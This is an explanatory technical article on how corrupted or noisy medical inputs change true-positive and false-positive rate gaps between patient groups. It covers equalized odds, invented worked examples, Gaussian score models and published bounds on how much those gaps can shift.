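# Subgroup fairness under input perturbation: how true-positive and false-positive rate gaps behave when medical inputs are corrupted

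## TPR gaps, FPR gaps and perturbed inputs

A medical prediction model uses patient data, such as an X-ray image or a set of laboratory values, to estimate whether a patient has a given condition. It can miss a condition that is present or report one that is absent. Subgroup fairness concerns whether the model makes these errors equally often in different groups of patients, such as women and men or older and younger people. Developers can check this on a clean test set, but hospitals also produce blurred or underexposed images and records with missing values. Two groups with equal error rates on the clean test set may have different rates on these inputs.

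Suppose a hospital tests a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from 2,000 patients, 1,000 in group 1 and 1,000 in group 2. It runs the model on the original images and then on the same images with simulated noise. The counts below are invented.

| | Patients | Flagged on clean images | Flagged on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, with pneumonia | 200 | 160 | 150 |
| Group 1, without pneumonia | 800 | 80 | 96 |
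| Group 2, with pneumonia | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Group 2, without pneumonia | 900 | 90 | 54 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. For group 1 on clean images it is 160/200, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of these patients whom the model misses. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here 80/800, or 10%. A gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups.

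| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap (group 1 minus group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, clean | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| TPR, noisy | 75% | 60% | +15 points |
| FPR, clean | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| FPR, noisy | 12% | 6% | +6 points |

Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, falls only from 88.5% on clean images to 88.0% on noisy ones, even though the model now misses 40 cases of pneumonia in group 2 instead of 20. Accuracy within group 2 rises from 89.0% to 90.6%, because the noise eliminates 36 false alarms and adds only 20 misses.

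The reason is prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition. For any group,

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR).

At group 2's prevalence of 10%, a one-point change in FPR affects accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in TPR. But the two errors harm people differently. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (2026) points out that a false negative may delay treatment, whereas a false positive may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. TPR and FPR measure these errors separately, and neither definition depends on prevalence.

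### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Most such models give each patient a score, and the hospital picks a threshold above which a patient is flagged. A shared threshold is the same for every group. Lowering a threshold flags more sick patients but also more healthy ones, so TPR and FPR rise together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold.

The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. It measures ranking and needs no threshold. Suppose one group has two sick patients, who score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones, who score 0.7 and 0.3. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.55, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 50%. If a second group's scores are all 0.2 lower, its ranking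 and AUC are the same, but at the same threshold its TPR is 50% and its FPR is zero.

Models with equal AUCs can therefore still have large TPR or FPR gaps. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None of the models had a statistically significant race difference in AUC within either hospital, but 107 had one in FPR at the first hospital and 54 at the second.

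### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two criteria that medical studies have since taken over. A model satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of group membership, given the true outcome. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, this means

P(flagged | group 1, Y = y) = P(flagged | group 2, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0,

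where Y = 1 stands for having the condition. The case y = 1 demands equal TPRs and the case y = 0 equal FPRs. Equal opportunity keeps only the demand for equal TPRs. The name comes from settings like lending, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan. In diagnosis, the corresponding "opportunity" is a sick patient's chance of being found.

The invented model satisfies equalized odds on clean images but violates even equal opportunity on noisy ones. This can happen because both criteria depend only on how the true outcomes, predictions and groups occur together in a particular dataset. Noise changes the predictions, so both criteria have to be checked again on the noisy images. The same applies to a stronger condition, that the score itself is independent of group given the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues note that the rates are then equal across groups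 at every threshold, but a check of this condition covers only the inputs tested.

A third criterion, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the patients' true condition. It suits diagnosis poorly when prevalence differs between groups. If 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 have pneumonia, a perfect model would flag those shares and fail the criterion. Demographic parity can also hide poor performance. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case that meets it with 60% accuracy for men and 30% for women.

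A model that flags nobody satisfies equalized odds perfectly, with a TPR and an FPR of zero in every group, and so does a model that flags everybody. This weakness matters a good deal once inputs degrade.

### "No Finding" and missed disease

Public chest X-ray datasets include a "No Finding" label, which is positive when none of the disease labels is. Predicting this label means identifying healthy patients, which reverses the usual meaning of the error rates. The negatives are the ill patients, and a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. If a group contains 400 ill patients and the model marks 60 of them "No Finding", the group's FPR for that label is 15%, and those 60 patients are missed cases.

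Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, defined the underdiagnosis rate as the FPR for "No Finding". They trained neural networks on three large public datasets, separately and combined, and used a single threshold for all groups. In the dataset from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for female, Black and Hispanic patients, for patients under 20 and for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Groups with a high FPR for "No Finding" tended to have a low FNR. This suggests that the model leaned towards calling these patients healthy, since a model that was simply less reliable for them should have had higher rates of both errors. The results differed in the dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, where the underdiagnosis rate was highest for men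 and for patients over 80, although the sample of patients over 80 was very small.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports the same inverse relation for a newer model, trained on images together with text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 points. Researchers dispute how much of such a gap comes from the model. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Bernhardt and others, who argue that differences in prevalence and label quality between groups complicate the study of underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves warn that software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and that nobody had checked its accuracy in each group.

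For labels that name a disease, the missed patients are the false negatives. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared FNRs for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), effusion and pneumothorax, but FPRs for "No Finding", in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Since FNR is 1 minus TPR, an FNR gap has the same size as the TPR gap and the opposite sign. To compare two studies, a reader has to know which rate each one used and for which label.

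### Signed gaps and the change in the gap

Studies also calculate the gap differently. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) computed the sex gap as the TPR of female patients minus that of male patients, so a negative number means the model misses disease more often in women. For attributes with several groups, such as race, they took each group's distance from the median TPR. They summarised each label by the spread between the groups with the highest and lowest TPR. For race, that spread averaged 22.6 percentage points across 14 labels and reached 44 for pneumonia.

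The spread between the highest and lowest group rates is convenient because it reduces any number of groups to one figure, but it is never negative, so it cannot show a reversal. Suppose that noise lowers group 1's TPR from 70% to 68% and group 2's from 78% to 60%. The spread is 8 points both before and after, so an audit that recorded only the spread would report no change. The signed gap (group 1 minus group 2) goes from −8 to +8 points, which shows that group 2 has fallen behind group 1.

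Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, can compress the result further into an equalized odds difference, which its *Common fairness metrics* page defines as the larger of the TPR difference and the FPR difference. For the invented pneumonia model, this would be 15 points on noisy images, which doesn't show which group is worse off or that there is also a 6-point FPR gap. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), which tests chest X-ray classifiers under simulated noise, likewise reports a worst-case difference between groups for equal opportunity. Such figures are fine for ranking models, but readers need each group's rates to see how noise affected that group.

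Write r₁ and r₂ for either rate in the two groups on clean inputs, and r₁′ and r₂′ for the same rate on perturbed inputs. Then

change in the gap = (r₁′ − r₂′) − (r₁ − r₂) = (r₁′ − r₁) − (r₂′ − r₂).

The change in the gap is group 1's change in rate minus group 2's change in rate. In the pneumonia example, this gives −5 − (−20) = +15 points for the TPRs and +2 − (−4) = +6 points for the FPRs. The identity holds for any noise and any model, provided both sides use the same two groups in the same order. With three or more groups, the groups with the highest and lowest rates may change between the clean and noisy runs. The identity then still holds for each fixed pair, but not for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The threshold should also stay the same, or the result mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of moving the threshold.

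Equal rates on clean data do not imply equal rates on degraded data, because they do not determine how much each group's rate changes (r₁′ − r₁ and r₂′ − r₂). A stable gap shows only that both groups' rates changed by the same amount, which may be large. If noise cuts the TPR from 80% to 40% in both groups, the gap stays at zero while the model misses most of the sick patients in each. A gap can also shrink because performance worsens for the better-served group, which is known as levelling down.

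### Corruptions, attacks and swapped words

A perturbation is any change to a model's input that does not alter the patient's true condition. Researchers perturb inputs for different purposes, and a result about one kind of perturbation is poor evidence about another.

A corruption imitates ordinary degradation and is not chosen to mislead the model. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (2026), a study of wrist-fracture radiographs, lists underexposure, patient motion, distortion during file transfer and smartphone photographs of a screen. In patient records, the usual corruption is a missing value. The standard template for testing corruptions comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 types of corruption to everyday photographs, each at five levels of severity.

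An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes to make a particular model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer over the corruptions that occur in practice, and adversarial robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer under any change within a small size limit. A TPR gap under attack therefore describes what an attacker could do to each group, and it may be very different from the gap that a failing detector produces. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found the same division in 274 health studies. They treated domain shift, such as a move to a new hospital, as a separate category because the patients change along with the images.

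In a different kind of test, the researcher changes only a demographic word in the record, such as "White" to "Black" or "male" to "female", and checks whether the output changes. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, did this with 705 dental X-rays and three commercial models. All three models changed some of their recommendations, but the changes were small, at less than 6% of the width of one category on the rating scales. Some models also gave different output when a field read "Not stated" than when the field was absent. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, found much larger effects in written case descriptions. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of a major depression diagnosis were about six times as high for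 Black patients as for White patients with identical symptoms. When the symptoms clearly met the criteria for anorexia, nearly every answer was anorexia, whatever the patient's group.

A swap test shows whether a model's answer depends on the demographic word. It does not measure TPR or FPR, because it compares the model's two answers with each other rather than with the patient's true condition, so Saravi and colleagues describe their result as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias. Passing the test also does not rule out a TPR or FPR gap. The chest X-ray models that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained took only images as input, with no word for race or sex, and their error rates still differed between groups.

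## How a perturbation changes each group's error rates

### When only prevalence changes

Some changes in a hospital's patients don't affect the TPR and FPR gaps. Suppose pneumonia becomes more common in one group, but sick and healthy patients in that group each still produce the same kinds of X-ray as before. The group then has more sick patients, but the model flags the same share of them as before, and the same share of the healthy ones.

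Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, state this as a theorem. Write X for the model's input, Y for the true condition and A for the group. They assume that P(X | Y, A), the distribution of inputs among patients with the same group and the same true condition, stays fixed. The prevalence P(Y = 1 | A) may change by a different amount in each group. A group's TPR is

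TPR = P(score ≥ threshold | Y = 1, A).

The model calculates the score from X, so this probability depends only on P(X | Y = 1, A), which stays fixed. Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives the same result for the FPR. The theorem holds for any model and any thresholds, including thresholds that differ by group, so a model that satisfies equalized odds before such a change also satisfies it afterwards. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this invariance in one sentence of *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*.

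Other quantities do drift. The flag rate is the share of a group that the model flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are really sick:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

PPV = prevalence × TPR / flag rate.

On clean images, the hypothetical pneumonia model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. Prevalence is 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 2, so the model flags 24% of group 1 and 17% of group 2. If prevalence in group 2 rises to 30%, the model flags 31% of that group, and the difference in flag rates (group 1 minus group 2) goes from +7 to −7 points. The PPV in group 2 rises from 47% to 77%. An audit based on flag rates or PPV would show a large change in fairness, although the model still misses 20% of sick patients in each group.

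Asiaee and Aryan checked this on simulated data with two groups, varying their prevalences from 10% and 70% to 70% and 10%. The sum of the TPR and FPR differences stayed at about 0.03, while the difference in flag rates ranged from near zero to over 0.2. They built the simulation so that the assumption held, so the results test the algebra but not the assumption itself. When they chose separate thresholds to equalise the flag rates, the sum rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, so hospitals that correct drifting flag rates this way could widen the gaps in error rates.

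Corrupting the inputs does not change prevalence, but it does change P(X | Y, A). Blurring X-rays, for example, changes the distribution of images for both sick and healthy patients. The theorem therefore no longer applies, and the gaps may stay the same but are not guaranteed to.

The assumption can also fail without any corruption. Asiaee and Aryan consider it most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes but the link between features and outcomes does not. In medicine, a rise in prevalence often changes how severe the typical case is. Suppose half of a group's pneumonia patients have severe disease and half have mild disease, and the model flags 95% of the severe cases and 65% of the mild ones. The TPR is 80%. If a screening programme then finds many more mild cases, raising their share to three quarters, the TPR falls to 72.5%, even though image quality and the model's detection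 rates for severe and mild cases are unchanged. If the programme reaches only one of two groups that had the same TPR, a gap of 7.5 points opens between them.

### A Gaussian model of the scores

A simple model of the scores shows what can happen once P(X | Y, A) does change. Suppose the scores of a group's sick patients follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean that lies m above the threshold and a standard deviation, or spread, of s. Then

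TPR = Φ(m/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If m = 1 and s = 1, the threshold is one standard deviation below the group's mean, and the TPR is Φ(1) = 0.841.

Zero-mean random noise leaves m unchanged and increases s. If the noise is independent of the scores, its variance adds to theirs, so raising s from 1 to 2 takes noise with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. A corruption that lowers every score by the same amount reduces m and leaves s unchanged. The cases below apply these changes to two groups. The gap is group 1's rate minus group 2's, calculated before rounding.

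| Case | m in groups 1 and 2 | s in groups 1 and 2 | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.150 |
| A, equal noise | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.691 | 0.599 | 0.093 |
| A, all scores 0.5 lower | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.191 |
| A, noise in group 1 only | 1 and 0.5 | 4 and 1 | 0.599 | 0.691 | −0.093 |
| B, clean | 4 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
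| B, equal noise | 4 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.136 |

The same noise narrows the TPR gap in case A and widens it in case B. The narrowing in case A is levelling down, since both groups' TPRs fall and group 1's falls more. In case B, the model looks nearly perfect and nearly fair on clean inputs, with TPRs of 100% and 98%, but noise lowers group 2's TPR by 14 points and group 1's by only 2.

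The derivative of the TPR with respect to s explains the difference. With z = m/s,

d(TPR)/ds = −(1/s) × zφ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A 1% increase in s therefore costs a group about zφ(z) percentage points of TPR.

| z | TPR | Points of TPR lost per 1% increase in s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

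The loss is greatest at z = 1, where the TPR is 0.841. A group with a much higher TPR has few patients near the threshold, so a little noise moves very few across it. A group with a TPR near 0.5 has many patients near the threshold, but about as many cross upwards as downwards. A group with a TPR around 0.84 has many patients just above the threshold and fewer just below, so more cross downwards than upwards. In case A, group 1, the better-served group, is near this point, so the gap starts to close at once. In case B, group 2 is nearer to it, with a TPR of 0.977, and reaches it as the noise grows, while group 1's TPR has barely fallen.

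Cases A and B are really two stretches of one curve. Only the ratio m/s matters, so case B with s = 4 has the same TPRs as case A with s = 1. If severity keeps increasing in case B, the gap widens from 0.023 to a peak of 0.161 and then narrows again. For a common spread s, the peak is where both groups lose at the same rate:

s² = (m₁² − m₂²) / (2 ln(m₁/m₂)).

This gives s = 2.94 in case B and s = 0.74 in case A, so the clean scores in case A, with s = 1, are already past the peak. An experiment at a single severity level could therefore show the gap widening or narrowing for the same model and type of noise, depending on the level.

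The gap disappears at extreme severity. As s grows, m/s approaches zero and every group's TPR approaches Φ(0) = 0.5. With s = 100, case A has TPRs of 0.504 and 0.502. The FPRs also approach 0.5, so in the limit the model satisfies equalized odds but predicts no better than chance.

### False positives in the same model

If the scores of a group's healthy patients average n below the threshold with spread s, the group's FPR is Φ(−n/s). Noise pushes more healthy patients above the threshold, so the FPR rises towards 0.5 while the TPR falls towards 0.5. The FPR rises fastest in the group whose FPR is nearest 16%, for the same reason as before.

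Because m and n are separate quantities, the TPR and FPR gaps needn't move together, and a study that measures only one can easily miss a change in the other. If case A also includes healthy patients, with n = 2 in group 1 and n = 1 in group 2, the FPRs on clean inputs are 2.3% and 15.9%, so group 2 has more false alarms as well as more missed disease. Lowering all scores by 0.5, which leaves each group's AUC unchanged, reduces the FPRs to 0.6% and 6.7%. The FPR gap shrinks from 13.6 to 6.1 points, while the TPR gap grows from 15.0 to 19.1. With equal noise (s = 2), the TPR gap shrinks and the FPR gap grows slightly, from 13.6 to 15.0 points.

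### Groups with different natural spreads

So far both groups have started with the same spread. If their spreads differ, equal noise can create a TPR gap between groups whose clean TPRs are identical. Suppose group 1 has m = 1 and s = 1, and group 2 has m = 2 and s = 2. Both have z = 1 and a TPR of 0.841. Adding noise with a variance of 3 to both groups doubles the spread in group 1, from 1 to 2, but increases it in group 2 only from 2 to √7, or about 2.65. The TPRs fall to 0.691 and 0.775, a gap of about 8 points in favour of group 2. This gap cannot be predicted from the clean error rates alone, because they depend only on the ratio m/s.

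Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, analyse a closely related problem. They study noise that a developer adds on purpose to protect privacy, and they compare how separable sick and healthy patients are in each group, or more generally positive and negative cases. Their measure is Chernoff information, which bounds the error of the best possible classifier: the higher it is, the smaller the error can be. When positive and negative cases both follow normal distributions with the same variance σ², and their means are a distance D apart, adding noise of variance η² gives

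Chernoff information = D² / (8(σ² + η²)).

As the noise grows, the gap between two groups' values can shrink steadily, shrink to zero and then reopen with the other group's value higher, or rise to a maximum and then slowly fall.

In the example of the first path, one group has D = 16.5 and a standard deviation of 2.43, and the other has D = 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.55. On clean data the two groups are about equally separable, and the formula gives a difference of 1.3. Adding noise with a variance of about 1 triples the difference to 3.9, because the noise is small relative to the first group's spread and large relative to the second's. In the example of the second path, the group with the tighter scores starts 11.1 ahead but loses that lead by the time the noise variance reaches 2.0. The other group then leads, but never by more than about 0.13.

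These results concern the best classifier a developer could fit to each group separately, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so they don't give the TPR gap of an existing model with a shared threshold. But they confirm that widening, narrowing and reversal under equal noise aren't limited to one choice of threshold, because the difference in task difficulty between the groups can change in the same ways.

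### Noise in one group only

In the fourth row of the table, noise affects only the better-served group, and the gap reverses from 0.150 to −0.093 even though Group 2's scores haven't changed. Such unequal corruption can arise when, for example, one group's scans come mostly from older machines.

*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that a hospital can have little room to compensate by changing how it acts on the model's output. For example, one yes-or-no test might be wrong for 10% of patients in each group, while another is always right in group 1 and wrong for 20% of patients in group 2. If the groups are the same size, both tests are wrong for 10% of patients overall.

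Suppose a doctor who ignores group membership treats a share *a* of the patients who test positive and a share *b* of those who test negative. With the first test, TPR and FPR are equal across groups for any *a* and *b*. With the second, the TPR is *a* in group 1 and 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* in group 2. These are equal only if *a* = *b*, which means the doctor ignores the test result. So if the doctor must satisfy equalized odds, the second test is useless, even though it is as accurate overall as the first.

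A graded score gives the doctor more options than a yes-or-no answer, because the doctor can choose a different share for each score. But equalized odds imposes two conditions and a shared threshold is a single number, so in general no shared threshold will meet both.

### Limits of the Gaussian model

The model shows what is possible, but it does not reliably predict how a particular X-ray classifier will behave, because real corruptions shift and reshape the distribution of scores as well as widening it. For example, underexposure may lower the scores of sick patients and barely affect those of healthy ones. A neural network also transforms its input in complicated ways, so equal noise in the pixels need not produce equal noise in the scores.

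The prediction that rates reach 0.5 under extreme noise is particularly fragile because it assumes that noise scatters scores widely on both sides of the threshold. A network that receives an unreadable image may instead give nearly every patient the same score, and so flag nobody or everybody. The gaps still vanish, but all the rates are 0 or all are 1.

A group's scores also may not follow a single bell curve. If half of the sick patients have obvious disease and half have faint signs, a mild corruption may cause the model to miss most of the patients with faint signs but none of those with obvious disease. The rule that losses peak near a TPR of 0.84 would then apply within each half, and the group's overall TPR would be a bad predictor of its loss. Developers can plot the scores of sick and healthy patients in each group before and after a corruption to see whether the scores have shifted,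 spread or changed shape.

### Fitting a model to noisy data

Everything above concerns noise in the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Noise in the training data works differently because it changes the model itself. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, found that noise can harm one group more even when it is the same for everybody, the data are unlimited, the outcomes are correct, and one true relationship holds for both groups.

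They study linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose the true outcome y equals a patient's true value z, say a blood marker, but the developer sees only x = z + u, where u is random noise. A model fitted to x and y learns a slope that is too shallow:

slope = variance of z / (variance of z + variance of u).

This is sensible because an extreme reading is probably extreme partly by chance, so the best guess is closer to the average. But that average is taken over all patients together.

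Take two equally large groups in which z averages 1 and 4, with a variance of 1 within each group, and noise with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 2.5. The overall variance is 1 within the groups plus 1.5² = 2.25 between them, or 3.25. The slope is then 3.25/4.25 = 13/17, and the fitted line is

prediction = (13/17)x + 10/17.

The average prediction is 23/17 for the first group, whose true average is 1, and 62/17 for the second, whose true average is 4. So the model overestimates the first group by 6/17 and underestimates the second by 6/17, and the gap in the mean residual (the true value minus the prediction) is 12/17, or about 0.71. Khani and Liang give the general rule for a single feature. Multiply the difference in group means by the true slope and by the noise's share of the total variance: here 3 × 1 × 4/17. (The total variance of 8/3 printed in their own example doesn't follow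 from the groups as stated. It would be correct if the group with the lower mean were twice as large as the other, instead of half as large.)

The mean squared error, a standard measure of overall performance, is 13/17 in both groups. An audit that compared only squared errors would therefore find the model fair, even though it systematically underestimates one group. Mean squared error differs between groups when the groups have different variances, or when they differ in both size and mean.

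Giving the model each patient's group removes the gap in the mean residual, because the model can then shift each reading towards that group's average. In the example, however, two patients with the same true value but different groups would receive predictions that differ by 1.5 on average. Khani and Liang treat this difference as a second kind of unfairness, and the noise makes it impossible to avoid both.

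They also added equal noise to the features in three real datasets, on crime rates, law students' grades and school pupils' grades. Without group information, the gap in the mean residual grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose features had similar averages. None of the data were medical, and real features violate several of the assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

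### The same noise at test time only

If the model is instead fit to clean data and the noise is added only when a hospital uses it, the model learns the true relationship, so it predicts x = z + u. The noise and the residual both average zero in each group, so the gap of 12/17 does not appear.

A gap reappears as soon as the hospital applies a threshold. Suppose a patient has the condition if the true value z exceeds 2.5, and the model flags anyone whose reading x exceeds 2.5. On clean data it makes no mistakes. With noise of variance 1, the rates become:

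| | Mean of z | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 66% | 11% |
| Second group | 4 | 89% | 34% |

With noise, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates both grow from zero to about 24 percentage points. In the first group, only the highest 7% of patients have the condition, and most of them are just above the cut-off, so noise easily pushes them below it and the model misses their disease. In the second group, most sick patients are far above the cut-off, but the few healthy ones are just below it, so noise leads the model to raise false alarms.

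Refitting the model to noisy data would not reduce these errors. The refitted line predicts 2.5 when the reading is 2.5, so it flags the same patients. A hospital can't infer from equal mean residuals that the groups have equal TPRs.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The result in the last example depends on how far each patient is from the cut-off. A model with many inputs has a decision boundary instead, the surface that separates the inputs it flags from those it does not. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing groups by their distance from this boundary. They say that a model has robustness bias if one group lies significantly closer to or farther from the boundary than the others.

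Their toy example has two groups that a model classifies with 100% accuracy. A perturbation of a given size can push 70% of the first group across the model's decision boundary, but only 30% of the second. With a different boundary that also classifies everyone correctly, a perturbation of the same size can push 30% of each group across. Both models have the same error rates on clean data, so any test of equalized odds on that data would give them the same result, and only the groups' distances from the boundary distinguish them.

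For each group, they calculate the share of members whom the model classifies correctly and who are farther than a distance τ from the boundary. Plotting this share against τ shows how quickly the group's correct classifications become vulnerable as the size of the change grows. For a simple linear classifier, the distance has an exact formula. For a neural network, they estimated it in two ways. They searched for a small change that alters the answer, which gives an upper bound on the distance. They also used a smoothing method, which gives a radius within which the answer of a smoothed version of the network almost certainly stays the same. On the linear classifier, where they could check the estimates against the exact distance, the search methods correctly identified whether a group was closer or farther than the rest in 125 of 151 comparisons. The smoothing method did so in 101, which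 is not much better than guessing.

They applied these methods to networks that were common in 2020, including a set that predicted age from photographs of faces. People labeled Black in the dataset tended to be closer to the boundary across the models, while some other groups were closer in one model and farther away in another. So part of the bias comes from the data and the rest from the particular model, and a hospital can't assume that a finding about one classifier applies to its replacement.

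These distances measure the shortest route across the boundary, which an attacker would look for. Random noise rarely moves an image in that direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values, and independent noise in all of them has a total length about 224 times its size along any single direction. So a group's images can be very close to the boundary by Nanda and colleagues' measure, yet their predictions can stay the same under a good deal of ordinary sensor noise. If the boundary is fairly flat, the closer group's predictions should still change first as noise increases. Blur or underexposure, which change all pixels in a coordinated way, may affect the groups in a different order.

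Training a model to be fair can reduce the distances between inputs and its decision boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compares optimal models with and without fairness constraints and finds that the fair model has the smaller average distance. Stricter constraints reduce it further. The paper is about adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show that fair models perform worse with blur or missing values, but it does give a reason to test them. Training that equalizes error rates on clean data may also leave inputs closer to the boundary.

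### Bounds on the change in the gap

If a hospital knows roughly how strong a perturbation can be, it might want a guarantee that the gap will not exceed a certain size. Chen and colleagues derived a general one. Let B₁ and B₂ be the largest shifts that could occur in the two groups' data, and L₁ and L₂ the fastest rates at which the gap can grow per unit of shift in each group. Then

gap after the shift ≤ gap before + L₁B₁ + L₂B₂,

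where "gap" means its size, ignoring the sign.

The Gaussian model shows how the bound works and why it is loose. If the shift is measured as the logarithm of the factor by which s increases, no group loses TPR faster than 0.242 per unit, the maximum of zφ(z). Doubling s is a shift of ln 2 = 0.693, so the bound allows the gap to grow by 2 × 0.242 × 0.693 = 0.34. The gap grew by 0.11 in case B and shrank in case A. The bound is loose because it adds the two groups' possible changes as if one group gained while the other lost, whereas noise usually harms both. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their bound for flag rates overestimates the change when both groups move in the same direction.

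Chen and colleagues also give more specific results for equal opportunity, but only under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes while the probability of disease for any given input stays the same. Corruption generally changes that probability. A sharp image without visible signs of pneumonia is good evidence that the patient is healthy, but a very noisy image without visible signs is weaker evidence. Corruption therefore falls outside both special cases they work out, leaving only their general bound, whose constants a hospital would struggle to estimate.

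A newer bound fits corruption better. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, hold each person's group and true condition fixed and let only the inputs move. In the simplest version, every input may move by at most a distance δ. To make the TPR gap (group 1 minus group 2) as large as possible, an adversary would push group 1's sick patients up across the boundary and group 2's sick patients down. The largest possible increase is therefore

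the share of group 1's sick patients who are unflagged and within δ of the boundary

+ the share of group 2's sick patients who are flagged and within δ of it.

Swapping the groups gives the largest possible decrease. Healthy patients give the corresponding limits for the FPR gap.

In case A, suppose each patient's score can move by up to 0.5. Of group 1's sick patients, 9% are less than 0.5 below the threshold, and 19% of group 2's are less than 0.5 above it. Moving all of these patients across the threshold would widen the gap by 0.28, from 0.150 to 0.433. In the other direction, the gap could fall by at most 0.30, to −0.150. Lowering every score by 0.5 produces a gap of 0.191. The bound is exact for an adversary who can change each patient's score separately, but pessimistic for a failing detector that affects all images in much the same way.

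Its components are still informative because they show which patients' scores could cross the decision threshold. A hospital can count these patients in each group using the scores from a clean test set, provided it can work out how far a given level of noise or blur would move a score.

Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler condition, which divides the share of all patients who are near the boundary by the share who belong to the smaller of the two sets being compared. In the invented pneumonia test, the 100 sick patients in group 2 are 5% of the 2,000 patients. If 4% of all patients, or 80 people, are within reach of the boundary, the condition allows the TPR gap to grow by up to 4/5, or 80 points. The condition uses only the total number near the boundary, so it has to allow for the possibility that all 80 are sick members of group 2. For a group this small, it guarantees almost nothing,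 and an auditor needs the separate counts for each group.

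## Gaps caused by the shared threshold and gaps in ranking

A model can have a TPR or FPR gap because it ranks one group's patients less well, so that a sick patient in that group is less likely to score higher than a healthy one. A gap can also arise when the model ranks both groups equally well but gives one group higher scores overall, because a shared threshold then flags more of that group's sick and healthy patients. A hospital can correct a difference in score level by adjusting the threshold for each group, but correcting a difference in ranking requires a better model or better images.

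### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, both averages are 0.5 higher. The shared threshold is 1.5. Within a group, the AUC depends only on the distance between the two averages, so both groups have

AUC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

A corruption then adds 0.5 to every score. The gaps here are group B minus group A.

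| | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | FPR, A | FPR, B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, threshold 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Corrupted, threshold 1.5 | 0.841 | 0.933 | 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 |
| Corrupted, threshold 2.0 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.092 |

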